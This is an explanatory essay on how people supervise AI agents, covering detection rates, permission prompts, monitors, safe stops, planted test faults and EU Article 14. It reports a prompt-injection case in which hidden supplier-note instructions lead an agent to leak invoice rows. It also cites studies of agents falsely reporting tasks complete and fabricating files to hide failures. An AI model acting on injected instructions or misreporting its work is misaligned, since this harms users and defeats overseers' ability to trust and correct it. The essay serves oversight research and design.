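People caught a larger share of faults where faults were more common, which fits the older finding that observers miss more signals when signals are rare. But they also had minutes to judge a program or an answer and perhaps a few seconds to judge a prompt, and the kinds of fault differed. Nobody has varied only how often an agent fails while keeping the task and the time the same.

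Successes also differ in value. Stopping a command prevents all of its harm, but finding a defect in finished code prevents harm only if nobody has used the code yet, and the person who finds it still has to repair it. Faster supervision can also be worse. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, attempts that missed the defect took little more than half as long as those that fixed it, so a measure of time alone would have favoured the misses.

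Zhou and colleagues assume that a check always reveals any mistake. But in their own study of eight people, participants failed to identify an existing mistake in five of 40 trials. In the five-step example, the agent's first run contains at least one mistake 68 percent of the time. If the only check came at the end and caught 39 percent of mistakes (the average detection rate for silent defects over both rounds), about 42 percent of tasks would end with an undetected mistake.

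Checks in the middle would give the user more chances to notice a mistake, but missing it at a check also misdirects the later search for it. In the model, everything before a successful check counts as correct, so a user who wrongly confirmed step 2 and later saw that the result was wrong would start looking at step 3, after the mistake began.

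## Which lessons carry over to AI agents

Four experiments and a few sets of company logs are a small basis for deciding how people should supervise agents, so designers also borrow lessons from aviation and process control. Those lessons apply only where agents share the features that produced the older results. The table compares seven of those features.

| Feature | Aircraft | Plants | AI agents | Older lesson |
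|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of action | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to hours | Often under a second, but most agents can wait | Holds |
| Known dynamics | Well understood | Mostly understood | Vary by task and change with each new model | Weakens |
| Clear signs of failure | Usually, from instruments | Usually, from instruments | Often none | Weakens |
| Reversibility | A crash is permanent | Some damage is permanent | Most actions are reversible | Holds for the few that are not |
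| Trained, full-time operators | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Weakens for results from professionals |
| Systems per person | Two pilots to one aircraft | A crew to one plant | Often several agents | Holds, and matters more |
| Misreporting | A faulty instrument | A faulty instrument | The agent writes its own report | Fails if the supervisor relies on that report |

### Speed, dynamics and signs of failure

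Nuclear engineers and Bainbridge agree that a machine has to act when harm would arrive before a person could respond. This holds for agents, which can delete a database faster than a user can read the command. But unlike an aircraft in flight, most agents can pause for an hour or a night before running a command and lose only time. Designers can therefore largely decide how long a person has to respond before a dangerous command runs.

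Duncan's formula for the checking interval requires a fault rate, and Sheridan's requires a measure of how fast the process drifts. Plants can estimate these from years of running the same equipment. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is harder with AI because its workings are opaque and its performance can change over time. If an agent completes 3,000 actions without a serious error, its rate of serious errors is probably below 1 in 1,000, but a new model may have a different rate, so the count has to start again.

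The formulas are still useful despite some of this ignorance, because their cost curves are flat near the minimum, so missing the optimum slightly makes little difference. This is reassuring when errors waste time, but not when a single error can do permanent damage.

Baum and colleagues point out that Sheridan developed his account of supervision for physical systems, where it is clear what counts as correct. A 60-degree bank is wrong on any airline flight, but whether an email is wrong can depend on what the user wanted. In an example from Baum and colleagues, an AI secretary declines each meeting for a good reason, such as a full diary, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students who need supervision. An alarm that judged each action separately would miss this pattern.

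A single harmful action can also look innocent. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request looks wrong. Alarms and quick glances will therefore catch a smaller share of faults than they do in a plant. Comparing different sources of evidence, which could have exposed the stuck valve at Three Mile Island, matters more.

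Late correction is often less of a problem with AI agents than with physical systems, because a developer can restore an earlier version of a file but nobody can recover gas from a burst pipe. The rule of acting before an irreversible step still holds, but few of an agent's actions are irreversible. Some are reversible only for a while. For example, a wrong figure in a spreadsheet takes seconds to fix until a colleague uses it to price a contract.

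### Supervisors and what they see

Pilots and reactor operators train for the job and take regular tests. An agent's user is usually trying to get other work done, and may be using the agent because they can't do the task themselves. Time limits that assume a trained crew are therefore too optimistic for most users. But results from students may apply better to agents' users than to reactor crews. Jamieson and Skraaning objected that the evidence for the lumberjack effect came mainly from students doing simple work, but this objection is weaker when the supervisor is an office worker who started using the tool last week.

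Some organisations assign people to oversight. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with statistics students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week, on top of teaching and grading. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments made any difference. A filter for choosing conversations made the task more stimulating but did not resolve that uncertainty. The project used the comments to update the assistant only once, so a better interface was unlikely to resolve it either. Eight tutors on one course can't show how common this is, but their experience fits Moray's warning about checks that never seem to achieve anything.

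One person can also run several agents at once, and Senders's calculation of attention applies directly. If each agent needs a two-minute check every ten minutes, five agents take up all of the supervisor's time. With a sixth, the supervisor has to skip or shorten checks. Making agents wait for their checks avoids this but reduces the time they save.

The older lessons transfer worst when the supervisor relies on the agent's own account of its work. The light at Three Mile Island misled operators in one fixed way, so engineers could correct it by making it show the valve's actual position. An agent writes a new report each time, and each can be wrong in a new way. Baum and colleagues cite a test in which agents reported tasks as complete when the system's state showed they were not. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, cites research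 in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or substituting other sources for ones they could not reach. A supervisor can instead check records that the agent cannot edit, such as a separate log of file changes and sent messages.

### Where people should step in

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi think that supervising agents, as companies now design them, makes people worse at supervising. Users get less practice at the underlying work, and frequent approval requests encourage them to approve quickly. The three also see a risk that autopilots never posed, because companies may train agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, this training could favour confident, easily skimmed reports over accurate ones.

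They propose adding deliberate friction at important moments, such as asking users to record their own decision before they see the agent's. They also suggest that employers rotate people between tasks, or between doing a task with and without AI, and have them regularly practise the underlying work unaided. Laboratory evidence gives some support to this last proposal, because Kessel and Wickens found that practice at controlling a system made people better at noticing its failures later.

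The evidence that supervising agents wears people down over time is weaker. Much of it comes from users' own accounts and from studies of other kinds of AI use, such as one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Those studies do not show whether a supervisor catches fewer of an agent's errors after a year. Airline pilots kept most of their hand-flying skill after long careers with automation, though they had more trouble with navigation and diagnosis.

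People might also adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people only evaluate what a search engine returns, whereas they have to authorise an agent's actions, and that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. That makes adaptation harder but not impossible. Designers would also have to use friction sparingly, because a 20-second question on each of 100 prompts a day would take about 33 minutes, and people might learn to answer it by reflex.

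In Baum and colleagues' scheme, the supervisor decides in advance what the agent's goals are, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand back control. Afterwards, she reads the records for patterns, such as the refused students, and revises her instructions. The scheme suits fast agents because she can make difficult decisions before anything urgent happens, as engineers do when they set a reactor's automatic shutdown limits.

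An agent that handles 30 messages an hour will get through 1,200 in a 40-hour week. A supervisor who read each one afterwards for ten seconds would need more than three hours, while a random sample of 60 would take ten minutes. If a fault affects one message in 20, the sample has about a 96 percent chance of including an example. But if the agent sent a confidential manuscript to the wrong person once, the sample has only a 5 percent chance of including that message. Sampling can therefore reveal common faults, but the supervisor has to rely on limits set beforehand to prevent rare, serious mistakes.

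Those limits fail if nobody foresaw the fault or if the agent doesn't follow them. Baum and colleagues also acknowledge that written limits and inspection records can create an illusion of control, with paperwork that satisfies a regulator but changes nothing. They accept that people should put off using a high-risk agent until they can both check its behaviour against its instructions and reliably correct it.

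Companies that sell automated review have a second AI review most individual actions and ask people to review plans and high-stakes steps. People have an advantage there because users know what they want, whereas a classifier has to infer it. Users also reject far more plans than commands, and the classifier stopped many more dangerous commands than Anthropic's testers did.

But automated review also determines which actions a person sees, so nobody can refuse the actions it wrongly allows. Ambiguous instructions are a likely source of such errors. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) chose ambiguous tasks for an independent stress test of an early version of auto mode. A user who gets one question in 3,300 actions, as in OpenAI's sample, may also know too little about the work to answer it well. If people reviewed a random sample of the actions the AI approved,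 they would at least see what it was missing.

Another argument for human approval is that if a named person approved an action, anyone it harmed knows who has to explain it. This argument doesn't depend on how many faults people catch. Faas and colleagues describe oversight as one of the few ways to fulfil a duty of care to students once an AI system comes between them and their teachers.

An approval makes someone accountable only if they had a real chance to refuse. Gaube and colleagues warn against making people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. According to Faas and colleagues, routine approval "supplies no oversight at all". If an employee clicks through 300 commands a day, their main role may be to take the blame when an AI agent causes harm.

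Baum and colleagues propose a way to keep someone accountable for an AI agent without requiring a person to approve every action. The supervisor must answer for any harm that her role required her to guard against, even if she could not have foreseen the particular action, because she had the chance to take precautions. She is not necessarily to blame, since she may be able to justify or excuse what happened. If the agent ignored reasonable limits, its provider must answer too. This approach holds people responsible where they had real choices, but it could be unfair to a junior employee whose employer chose the agent and dictated its limits.

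### Fewer but weightier checks

A designer can ask people to check less often and give them more information at each check. Hossain and colleagues tested how the content of a permission prompt affects decisions. Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four prompt designs, each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
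|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full history in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

In the invoice example, the last design showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising that information around the consequence lowered forbidden approvals by an estimated further 8 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of 20 points to an increase of 4. It made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 requests with either of the two fullest designs.

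The last design took about twice as long as the first, so a person could answer only half as many prompts in the same time. Whether that helps depends on which prompts are removed. If the remaining half includes every forbidden request, the share of forbidden actions that go ahead falls from 55 to 24 percent. But if the designer removes prompts at random, half of the forbidden actions go ahead unseen and people approve another 12 percent, for a total of 62 percent. To match the first design, the designer has to keep at least 59 percent of the forbidden requests.

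Older evidence supports giving people fewer things to check, because people with too many lower their standards to keep up. But faults stay rare even with longer prompts. The volunteers faced a forbidden request every second time, and someone who faces one in a thousand times may not read as carefully.

### Holding irreversible actions

AI agents can wait for someone to check an irreversible action more easily than a chemical plant can, because delaying an email does much less harm than delaying a chemical reaction. At the rate of irreversible actions in Anthropic's February study, an agent taking 1,000 actions would have to wait fewer than ten times.

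A fixed delay only helps if somebody checks before it ends. Suppose an agent's emails wait 30 minutes before they are sent, and the user checks the queue once an hour. The user sees only half of the emails in time, and if they recognise half of the bad ones they see, three-quarters of the bad emails still go out. If each email were held until the user had read it, half of the bad emails would go out. To stop more, the user would need better information about each email.

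The system also has to recognise what to hold. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces which data went into each file, using recorded events instead of the agent's account. It detected 89.2 percent of 120 forbidden steps. When the researchers let it block actions, the rate at which one agent carried out forbidden actions fell from 43.3 to 5.0 percent, with slight harm to legitimate work. They caution that the monitor offers no guarantee when tools are unfamiliar, rules are ambiguous or it cannot observe an action's effects.

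### Automatic safe stops

An agent that acts too fast for its supervisor to intervene needs an automatic stop, but stopping is safe only if the system can be left in the state it stopped in. A nuclear reactor, for example, still needs cooling after it shuts down. An agent can usually stop between actions, but if it stops while moving customer records, some could end up in both the old and new locations, or in neither. Designers can prevent this by grouping the changes so that either all of them take effect or none do.

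The trigger for stopping an agent should be independent of the agent, just as a plant's alarm should not depend on the sensor whose failure caused the problem. Baum and colleagues list uncertainty as one condition for handing back control, but an agent that is confidently wrong would not meet it. Their other conditions include high stakes and a gradual drift in behaviour, which a separate system could monitor.

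An automatic protection can be dangerous when it acts on bad information, as MCAS did. False stops by an agent's safeguards are usually less dangerous, but they may lead the user to turn the safeguards off. If a safeguard wrongly stops 1 action in 250, an overnight run of 3,000 actions will stop about 12 times. A sandbox avoids some stops by making certain actions impossible. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

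### Planted test faults

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether its reviewer catches them. A reviewer who misses them might get a break, a different task or more training. The vigilance experiments give reasons to expect some benefit. People who trained with frequent signals later detected more, and people became more reluctant to report a signal as they learned how rare signals were. If 1 item in 1,000 has a real fault, planting faults in ten others gives the reviewer 11 to find. Telling reviewers how they did would also give them the kind of feedback the tutors lacked.

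Planted faults also measure the detection probability, but a precise estimate takes many of them. A reviewer who catches 5 out of 10 could have a true rate anywhere from 19 to 81 percent. If the reviewer catches 50 out of 100, the range narrows to between 40 and 60 percent. A company could therefore assess a team within weeks but might need months to judge one person fairly.

The planted faults have to resemble real ones, or reviewers may learn to spot the fakes and still miss the real ones. They must also be harmless if a reviewer approves them. More suspicious reviewers will probably reject more legitimate work, and even alert reviewers can't catch a fault that the display doesn't show. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the scores to evaluate staff. The experiments on agents used planted faults to measure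 detection, but did not test whether regular planting makes people better at catching real faults.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable the people assigned to oversight, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

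- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected performance
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The second check adds little if the same poor photograph misleads both people.

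These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed whether or not technical standards are ready. For systems already on the market by those dates, the duties will generally apply only if the design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

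Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use, so the duties would cover one that screens job applicants but probably not one that writes ordinary business software. Baum and colleagues argue that limits set beforehand, inspection and conditions for stopping can together meet Article 14's requirements. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign competent people to oversee it.

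Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, which implies that a fast and dangerous system needs a fast response. But it sets no checking interval, response time or detection rate. Britain's nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can compare a design with a 30-minute rule. An agent that works unattended overnight could have a stop button and still do hours of harm before anyone presses it. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on human oversight, may provide more detailed guidance. The German standards body invited comments on it until 7 October 2026.
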